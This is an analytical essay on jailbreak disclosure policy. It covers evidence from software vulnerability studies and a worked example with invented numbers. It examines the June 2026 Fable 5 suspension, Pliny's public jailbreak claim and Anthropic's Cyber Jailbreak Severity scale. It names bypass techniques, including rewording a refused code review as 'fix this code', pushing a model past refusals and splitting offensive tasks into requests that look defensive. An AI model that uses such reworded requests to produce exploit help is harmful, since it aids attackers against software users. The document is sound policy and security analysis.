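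For defenders, the framework also asks whether they already knew and whether they can use the information. It then adds three questions:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness built into the fundamentals of the system?
- How difficult and costly is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

The case for publishing software flaws is reasonable, at least after the company has had time to write a patch, because attackers are fairly likely to find a flaw without help. Programmers can also often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

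Door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. For some viruses, scientists cannot develop a vaccine even if many of them read the published research.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble these harder cases because its misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Software that detects fake voices could help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely might mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would worsen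 misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

They were writing about AI research in general, and their main reason applies only partly to jailbreaks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did after the Amazon finding, and this is the easiest kind of fix to spread. In this respect, a jailbreak is more like a flaw in a website than a fake voice on the telephone.

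Other features of jailbreaks favor secrecy. The weakness may be inherent in useful models, since a model that helps biologists and programmers has to answer many questions that resemble dangerous ones. Potential victims also gain little from learning the prompt. A company that hears of an unpatched flaw in its email software can switch the software off, but knowing which prompt produced instructions for making a pathogen doesn't help anyone protect a city from it.

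The main uncertainty is what attackers could find for themselves. Shen and colleagues counted 803 user accounts that had shared jailbreaks, including 28 whose users kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. In 2026, public techniques were still enough to build universal jailbreaks. Publishing another jailbreak built from public techniques helps attackers less than publishing one that took specialists months to develop. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same finding. If every researcher reasoned that way, every finding would be published, so they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

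Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, not the other benefits of openness. They note that some transparency about research inside AI labs would be necessary to hold the labs accountable. A publication that slightly helps attackers could therefore still be justified if a court or the public learned something important from it that they could not learn more safely.

### The evidence from software

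The strongest result in favor of publishing software flaws is that it speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked flaws, to see how long companies took to release patches. Disclosure made a company that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. This supports the old complaint that companies delay repairs when flaws are kept secret.

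Publication also leads to earlier attacks. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws announced to everyone immediately with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

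The total number of attacks, however, was about the same under both policies. Attacks on flaws published immediately also ended sooner, which Mitra and Ransbotham took as a sign that defenders had protected themselves faster. In their summary for LSE Business Review, they declined to conclude that private reporting was better. Equal numbers of attacks can still do different amounts of harm, because early attacks catch people before they can prepare, and for a biological weapon the first success matters far more than the total number of attempts.

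A study of software flaws that attackers had exploited in secret offers evidence both for and against disclosure. For *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited flaws before those flaws were public, and found 18 such flaws. Before disclosure, attackers had exploited the flaws for an average of 312 days, using 15 of them against fewer than 1,000 of these computers each. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

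A few attackers had exploited the flaws undisturbed for most of a year while they were secret, and publication drew many more. Bilge and Dumitras thought the increase most likely came from criminals reusing attacks that had already worked. But the 18 flaws were unusual because attackers had found all of them first. Comparing the periods before and after disclosure also can't show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret for longer.

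Patches can themselves alert attackers to flaws. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks fell when a company patched a flaw the public already knew about. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and dropped quickly afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the surge that Bilge and Dumitras saw. The two studies used different data and samples of flaws, and Bilge and Dumitras looked only at flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in secret.

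The form of the information also matters, because attackers can quickly put working code to use. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, the security firm Trustwave set up decoys that imitated five common business systems and watched them for six months. Attackers began exploiting one flaw within six days after demonstration code for it was released, and another within 17 days. A jailbreak prompt needs even less preparation, since a user can try it as soon as it appears.

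Mitra and Ransbotham's study is the most useful of these for jailbreaks because it compares two policies that a finder could choose between. The total number of attacks barely changed, but that result depended on defenders responding quickly. A developer with good safeguards might do even better than the firms in the study because its users don't have to install anything, but one that ignores reports or blocks only one version of the prompt would do much worse.

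### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose four attackers have found a jailbreak themselves, and publishing the prompt would raise the number who have it to 200. An attacker-day is one day on which one attacker can use the jailbreak. The finder might keep quiet forever, publish at once, or agree to an embargo, a limited period in which the finder and the developer keep the jailbreak private.

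| What happens | Attackers and days | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, with a fix after 120 days | 4 × 120 | 480 |
| Immediate publication, with a fix after 20 days | 200 × 20 | 4,000 |
| A 45-day embargo, with a fix on day 40 | 4 × 40 | 160 |
| The same embargo, but the fix fails for 30 days after publication | 160 + (200 × 30) | 6,160 |

The embargo gives the best result if the fix holds and the worst if it fails. A successful embargo saves 320 attacker-days compared with slow secrecy, but if the fix fails, 200 attackers would cancel that saving in less than two days. If the chance of a 30-day failure is more than about 5%, slow secrecy is safer on average. The case for the embargo therefore depends on the fix surviving publication. That can't be taken for granted, because rewording made many blocked prompts work again on GPT-3.5.

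Immediate publication does worse than slow secrecy because it multiplies the number of attackers by 50 while making the fix only six times faster. It would do better if it attracted fewer than 24 attackers in total, or if the developer could fix the model in less than two and a half days. With 200 attackers and a 20-day fix, secrecy would have to last 1,000 days to be as bad. Someone who thinks most attackers already have the jailbreak would use a much smaller multiplier and might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

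The embargo's advantage comes entirely from the faster fix. If the developer would have repaired the model by day 40 anyway, the finder could stay silent afterwards and the total would still be 160, with no risk from publication. The security argument for a deadline works only if the deadline makes the developer hurry. The 2010 study of patches gives this some support. If a fix has the same chance of arriving each day, multiplying that chance by 2.5 would cut the average wait from 120 days to 48. But that study measured the effect of actual disclosure, and a promise to publish in 45 days may put less pressure on a company.

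The totals also depend on what the finder publishes. Suppose the finder leaves out the prompt and describes the technique so generally that only ten attackers can work out the rest. A failed fix then adds 300 attacker-days instead of 6,000, for a total of 460, which is slightly better than slow secrecy.

Counting attacker-days gives every attacker the same weight, which suits fraud better than biological weapons. The four people who found the jailbreak on their own may be the most capable of the 200, or the one person willing to commit mass murder may be among the 196 who needed help finding it. If a jailbreak gives real help with a pathogen, even a small chance that publication reaches that person could outweigh months of faster repairs. This is the best reason to keep such a prompt private for longer than an ordinary software flaw.

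### Whether news of a jailbreak helps attackers

In all these cases, the danger is that attackers get a working method or its results. That justifies withholding the prompt until every affected model has a fix that works, and longer if variations might still succeed. It also justifies withholding a dangerous output indefinitely, because instructions for a weapon remain useful after the developer has fixed the model that produced them. Whether to publish a description of the technique is a matter of judgment, as the example of the ten attackers suggests.

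The argument that publishing a jailbreak helps attackers is much weaker against revealing only that the jailbreak exists, when the finder reported it and how serious it was. Defenders of secrecy can reply that even these facts encourage attackers, because people search harder when they know there is something to find, especially if it is rated as severe. The spike in attacks on newly patched software seems to support them. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers can sometimes build a working software attack from a public report or from the patch itself.

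But anyone who installs a software patch can compare the old code with the new and see what changed, whereas a new classifier normally stays on the developer's servers. Attackers can test which requests the classifier blocks, but they don't get a copy to examine, and a notice that the developer has fixed something gives them little idea where to start.

Attackers also already have good reason to expect that a search will succeed. Developers advertise large rewards for universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers have spoken publicly about their success, so attackers learn little from the news that one more jailbreak exists. More specific news could help them choose a target. For example, the report that government testers broke GPT-5.5 in six hours identified a model and gave a rough idea of the effort involved.

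Timing therefore matters even for a bare notice. In the invented example, suppose that a notice before the fix raised the number of attackers from four to eight. The developer would then have to fix the model in 60 days instead of 120 to keep the total at 480. Giving notice early might be worthwhile if a company has ignored a report for months. But it is a poor choice for a severe biology jailbreak that the developer is already working hard to fix, and a finder could reasonably wait.

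Once a jailbreak has been effectively fixed, people who read about it in a notice can't use it. Some may find a new one, but any news that a model can be jailbroken carries that risk, including a developer's own announcements. When Anthropic explained the suspension of Fable 5, it described roughly what the Amazon researchers had asked the model to do, which revealed more than a date or a severity rating would have.

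The hardest case is a jailbreak that the developer wrongly believes it has fixed. A notice may draw attackers to a weakness they can still exploit, but it may also prompt other researchers to test the fix and tell the developer that it doesn't work.

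## What outsiders could judge in the Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a confidential jailbreak report led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to reveal software flaws by asking it for fixes. The US government acted on their report within two days of hearing about it, but neither the government nor Amazon published it.

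### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. At this stage the public had Anthropic's account of how Fable's safeguards had performed in tests. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute knew more because they had taken part in the testing. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in the document it published with the model that the UK institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

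Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it was testing the model. At that point, only the two companies had the evidence. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to Anthropic's models.

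On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about Amazon's findings. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he raised them during a scheduled call on another subject, and officials suggested speaking to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*) that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. A White House official told them that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. What those companies had found remains unknown.

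On Friday, June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw both models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., spoke of a "national security threat", gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

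Lutnick's letter was also private. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company of an extra license requirement. The public learned of it through the press and from Anthropic, which said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

### What each side said

Officials described a serious breach. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

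Anthropic replied that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In the same statement, it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Readers who saw only the first claim could be misled, because Anthropic was complaining about what the government had shown it and already knew what Amazon appeared to have found.

The third account came from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist who runs Luta Security. Anthropic had privately given her the research paper, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had taken open-source code with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked three Anthropic models to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models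 to "fix this code" instead, Fable 5 complied, and the researchers used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris considered this everyday work in defending software, and she argued that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at that work.

| | Officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence they had | Amazon's findings, which the NSA had looked at, and calls from other companies | Officials' verbal account, and a report it believed was the basis for the order | A copy of the paper, from Anthropic |
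| What the jailbreak exposed | A national security threat | A few minor flaws that other models could also find | Ordinary defensive help |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed the warning aside | It never refused to fix anything | She had no direct knowledge of the calls |

Much of the disagreement is about severity. Fable 5 refused a request, then gave similar help when the researchers reworded it, so in a plain sense the rewording got past a safeguard. Moussouris would not call that a bypass, because the help was useful to defenders. Severity depends on details that only someone with the paper could check, such as how difficult the planted flaws were, how often the method failed and how much skill the manual steps required.

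Some details also came out slowly. On June 12, Anthropic described the flaws as "previously known". Moussouris added the next day that some were in code written for the test. A planted flaw is arguably harder to find, since a known flaw may have appeared in the model's training data. On June 30, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had left this out, although Moussouris had said that people could turn the test scripts into such code. These details make the jailbreak look somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first description did, though they don't show that it was dangerous.

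### Why the government acted

Even the full paper might not have explained the order, because officials gave the press several reasons for it. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which fixing the jailbreak would not have achieved. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

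The public argument over Amazon's paper was largely irrelevant if the China concern was decisive. If the jailbreak was decisive instead, it is harder to explain why the order covered only one company. Herrera and Nolan reported that Jassy had told Bessent the hacking abilities of all the leading models were worrying. An official answered in Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set.

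The two sides also disagreed about timing. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, while Anthropic's source said the government called at 1 p.m. Officials said the company had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes of the first request. Call records and any written demands could settle most of this without helping an attacker. They would also help show whether Anthropic was slow to act, the part of the dispute that bears most directly on its accountability.

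### The fix and the return

Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material. It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. This is the best public evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

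The tests are weaker evidence of what the technique could do on harder material. If small models can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show how much of Mythos's greater skill the jailbreak had unlocked. The greater worry was that someone could use the same wording on unfamiliar code and find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the code, the prompts or the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly anyone had looked for such abilities.

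The same goes for the new classifier's success rate against Amazon's technique, which Anthropic put at over 99% and CyberScoop reported as 99.9%. Anthropic didn't say how many cases it tested or how much it varied the wording. A classifier can score high against one technique and much lower against similar ones.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could have given an independent view, but it does not appear to have published its findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick wrote on X that the department and Anthropic had worked closely to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Paubox reported.

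If the department's own testers at CAISI thought the original safeguards were as strong as Anthropic's summary says, it is unclear why the department had treated them as too weak to leave in place. Strong safeguards could still have one serious gap, and CAISI may have reached its view only after the order. Outsiders have only one sentence about the tests to judge by, and it was written by Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing.

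Users could at least observe the side effects of the fix. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer those instead. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this coding and debugging was the daily work of defense. This partly supports her original warning that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders, since Anthropic blocked the technique with roughly that effect.

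Amazon does not appear to have published the report since. In June it would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Anthropic's models, and said it did not share details of its discussions with governments. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, when Fable 5 returned, praised the new safeguards and said the division's own team had helped improve them, but did not describe the original finding. Amazon said its silence was its usual practice and did not mention any NDA, so banning restrictive bounty contracts might have made no difference in this case.

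### Consequences without public evidence

Anthropic faced consequences even though the jailbreak findings were confidential. In Bovens's terms, it answered to a forum that questioned it, judged it and imposed a heavy penalty, all within a day. But because of the secrecy, the public could not examine any evidence for that penalty.

This left outsiders unable to tell whether the jailbreak was serious and Anthropic had played down a danger to its customers and the public, or it was minor and officials had forced a widely used product off the market without good reason. Amazon, Anthropic and the government held the evidence that could show which was closer to the truth, and each had an interest in which account people believed.

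Outsiders couldn't easily run the test themselves, either. Anyone could have tried the technique on Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12, but few people knew about it then. The model was offline by the time Moussouris described the technique, and it came back with the new classifier in place. People could still check whether other models found flaws when asked to fix code, but they couldn't check how the original Fable 5 had behaved.

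About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models could do similar work, which was a good reason to doubt that Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so they were judging the order from their general knowledge of AI models and could say little about Amazon's evidence.

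The public therefore relied heavily on Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen. She had strong credentials, including a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and her account was more detailed than anything officials offered. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quoted, that Anthropic was not paying her. But the public could not know whether Anthropic had consulted anyone else, or how a more skeptical reader would have judged the same pages.

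Officials attacked the choice of expert on political grounds. A source told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her description of the paper. The administration publicly said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Both sides were asking people to trust someone's reputation instead of the evidence. An expert acceptable to both might have helped, as might an agreed way of rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic and several partners began drafting after the dispute.

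Congress had trouble getting the evidence too. On June 18, four members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and say who took part in them. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concern, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

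Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Kessler also said other agencies had not reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require it. Outsiders could learn from the testimony who was supposed to have assessed the risk, but not what the assessment found.

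Other developers also had reason to want those findings. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the president's June executive order. The order sets up voluntary government access to new models before release. A penalty can make an industry more careful, but companies learn more from it when they know what conduct the government punished. If they don't know, cautious developers may block more requests. Moussouris believes every US developer now faces pressure to do so.

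Some confidentiality was reasonable at the start, because publishing the details on June 12 would have been reckless if officials were right that the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Publication would have done little harm if Anthropic was right, and a summary would have supported its case. By June 15 Moussouris had already made the three key words public. From July 1, with the technique largely blocked, Amazon or the government could have released the number and type of flaws, the success rate, the results for other models and a dated record of who told whom, without disclosing a working prompt or exploit code.

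### The jailbreak that Pliny announced in public

In the same week, soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator instead announced publicly on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful information from the model on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape its behavior.

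Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It pointed to its classifiers and said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a known weakness of almost all language models. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that those that had contained only general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

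The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* points out that many researchers use the term for any method that produces answers the model was designed to restrict. Trained refusals are a safeguard, so getting past one is a jailbreak in this broader sense, even if the answer is harmless. Both sides could therefore describe the same screenshot accurately and still disagree about whether it shows a jailbreak.

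The other part is factual, and outsiders could not settle it from the screenshots. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may come from Opus. That could explain why Anthropic said some of the outputs weren't Fable's. Anthropic's records would show which model wrote each answer, but Pliny's followers could not see those records, and Anthropic did not fully disclose the technical basis for its objections.

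Outsiders could still judge more from the answers Pliny posted than from Amazon's report, which offered the public no such examples. They could read the answers and decide for themselves whether the information was dangerous or easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic also had to respond to particular examples, and it made specific claims that someone with access to its records could confirm or refute.

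Yet the published claim seems to have had less effect on Anthropic than the private one. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says a jailbreak claim by another researcher, whom it does not name, reportedly alarmed officials too. But accounts of the calls that led to the order focus on Amazon, whose chief executive could speak directly to the Treasury secretary.

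To establish what Pliny had shown, an independent reviewer would have needed the complete conversations, a record of which model produced each answer, and enough repeated attempts to rule out a lucky result. An expert would then have had to judge how much the answers could help an attacker. Pliny could have supplied the conversations, but only Anthropic could have confirmed which model produced the answers.

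## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it pointed out that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Developers usually rate a jailbreak's severity themselves. The rating affects how fast engineers work on a fix and, in a bounty program, whether the developer pays the finder and how much. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It gave no timetable for less severe jailbreaks.

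The rating can also determine whether the US government hears about a jailbreak, since Anthropic's promise to notify the government covers only "significant" ones. It also shapes what the developer says in public. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic described all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as "minor". A customer who can't see the findings has little other information for judging how serious they are.

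### Grading by the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI grade submissions to their biology bounties against rubrics that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that standards also vary between companies, so a finding that one developer puts in its top category might be of little interest to another. Critics of OpenAI's program objected that participants have no recourse if the company rejects their work.

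Well-connected testers have trouble too. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many leading developers. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. Testers are biased too, because higher severity grades bring them more money and attention. Their complaints therefore don't prove that the developers' grades are wrong.

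Developers have decent reasons to hide part of a rubric. A participant who knew what the graders were looking for could steer a model toward answers that score well but would be useless to an attacker. A biology rubric detailed enough to recognize correct instructions for making a weapon would have to contain some of those instructions. Neither reason applies to the general criteria, such as how much detail an answer needs or how the developer treats a technique that works only half the time.

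Developers have several motives to give jailbreaks low severity grades. A high grade embarrasses the company and costs money, since it can mean a larger bounty and urgent engineering work. The fix may also annoy customers, as Anthropic's new classifier did when it blocked routine coding more often.

Other motives push grades up. A safety team may prefer overrating a finding to missing a dangerous one. After June, a developer also has to worry about seeming to dismiss warnings, because officials accused Anthropic of dismissing Amazon's. But fear of the government could also push grades down if the developer expects a high grade to trigger another suspension. Without an independent grade for comparison, outsiders can't tell which of these motives affected the developer's grade.

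### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones. CJS-1 means low severity, CJS-2 medium and CJS-3 high. Anthropic intends jailbreaks at each level to be several times more serious than those at the level below.

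The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
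- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
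- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique in the first place.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that gave expert hackers an extraordinary capability but took a specialist days of prompting to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

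The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The output may be dangerous enough on its own to justify a higher level, for example if a narrow and unreliable technique happened to reveal a critical flaw in widely used software. The weakness may take a long time to fix. Or the jailbreak may be much more serious when combined with other open findings.

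The ban on lowering stops a developer from quietly reducing an inconvenient total, but it doesn't limit the judgments that produce the total. A developer that wanted a low rating would do best to argue about capability gain, since a 0 there settles the rating. Capability gain was also the main point in dispute over Fable 5. Officials believed the jailbreak opened up the model's full hacking abilities, which would make the gain high, while Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, which would make it low or zero. With the scale, the two sides would have known which tests mattered, but someone would still have had to run those tests and publish the results.

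### How Log4Shell's rating changes with the date

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain depends on the attacker's alternatives. In all three of its scenarios, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two scenarios involve an imaginary model in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak is severe. The third involves a present-day model. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

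It makes sense to rate a jailbreak by comparing what it reveals with what people can already get elsewhere, because otherwise a model that repeated a textbook would count as dangerous. But such a rating is hard to interpret without its date. A developer that took six months to grade a report might assign a lower level simply because other companies' models had caught up. Anyone judging the developer's response would need to know the level that applied when the report came in.

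The comparison also includes other developers' models. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking other companies' models, so the ratings of those jailbreaks fall. The lower ratings may accurately reflect the extra risk from each jailbreak, but they wouldn't show that anyone's safeguards had improved.

### Two identical jailbreaks, one of them secret

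A jailbreak technique gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating.

Suppose two testers find the same jailbreak, and one reports it privately while the other posts it on X. Assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and that 1–4 is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical. These cut-offs are invented for this example and are not Anthropic's.

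| | Reported privately | Posted on X |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 14 |
| Level | High (CJS-3) | Critical (CJS-4) |

With the cut-offs in the table, full marks for discoverability always add exactly one level. No confidential jailbreak could reach critical on points alone, because the other three axes add up to 12 at most. The grader would have to use discretion to raise it to critical. Different cut-offs could give a different result, because secrecy changes the level only when the missing points would have carried the total past the next cut-off. If critical began at 15, for example, both jailbreaks would be high.

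The rule rates secret methods lower because fewer attackers can use them, which makes sense for deciding what to do today. An engineer with time to fix only one of two otherwise equal jailbreaks should fix the one posted on X. A lower rating may also keep officials from treating a contained problem as an emergency.

A severity rating that is lower when a jailbreak is kept secret is a poor record of how weak the safeguards were, because the flaw in the model is the same either way. A developer that requires testers to sign an NDA helps to lower the rating, and could then say truthfully that its bounty had turned up nothing critical. A lower rating may also mean a slower fix, which gives attackers longer to find the method independently. Bilge and Dumitras showed that attackers find secret flaws in software, so other people may know about a jailbreak even if the tester has told no one.

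The wording is unclear about simple techniques. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to "fix this code", a routine programming task. Before the press reported the method, it was confidential, which suggests a score of 0, but it was also so easy to find that it was effectively public, which suggests the maximum score. A stricter rule would give 0 only to techniques that are both secret and hard to find.

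Publishing the four scores separately would answer most of the objection, because readers could ignore the 0 for discoverability and compare the other three. Software security already rates severity and likelihood of attack separately, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how bad a flaw is from 0 to 10, while another system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within 30 days.

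### The scale in use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a September 1 report on the model's tests, used the same four axes. The company said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or another recent model, Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak was universal, easy to turn into an attack and easy to discover, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that a tester found with difficulty and kept secret would not fit that description. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding one, and it reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic did not give CJS scores for any findings or say how many were high or medium severity.

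The report shows how a developer reclassifies testers' findings. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws, and reported 11 "candidate breaks". Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational, each of which the policy also allowed. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack.

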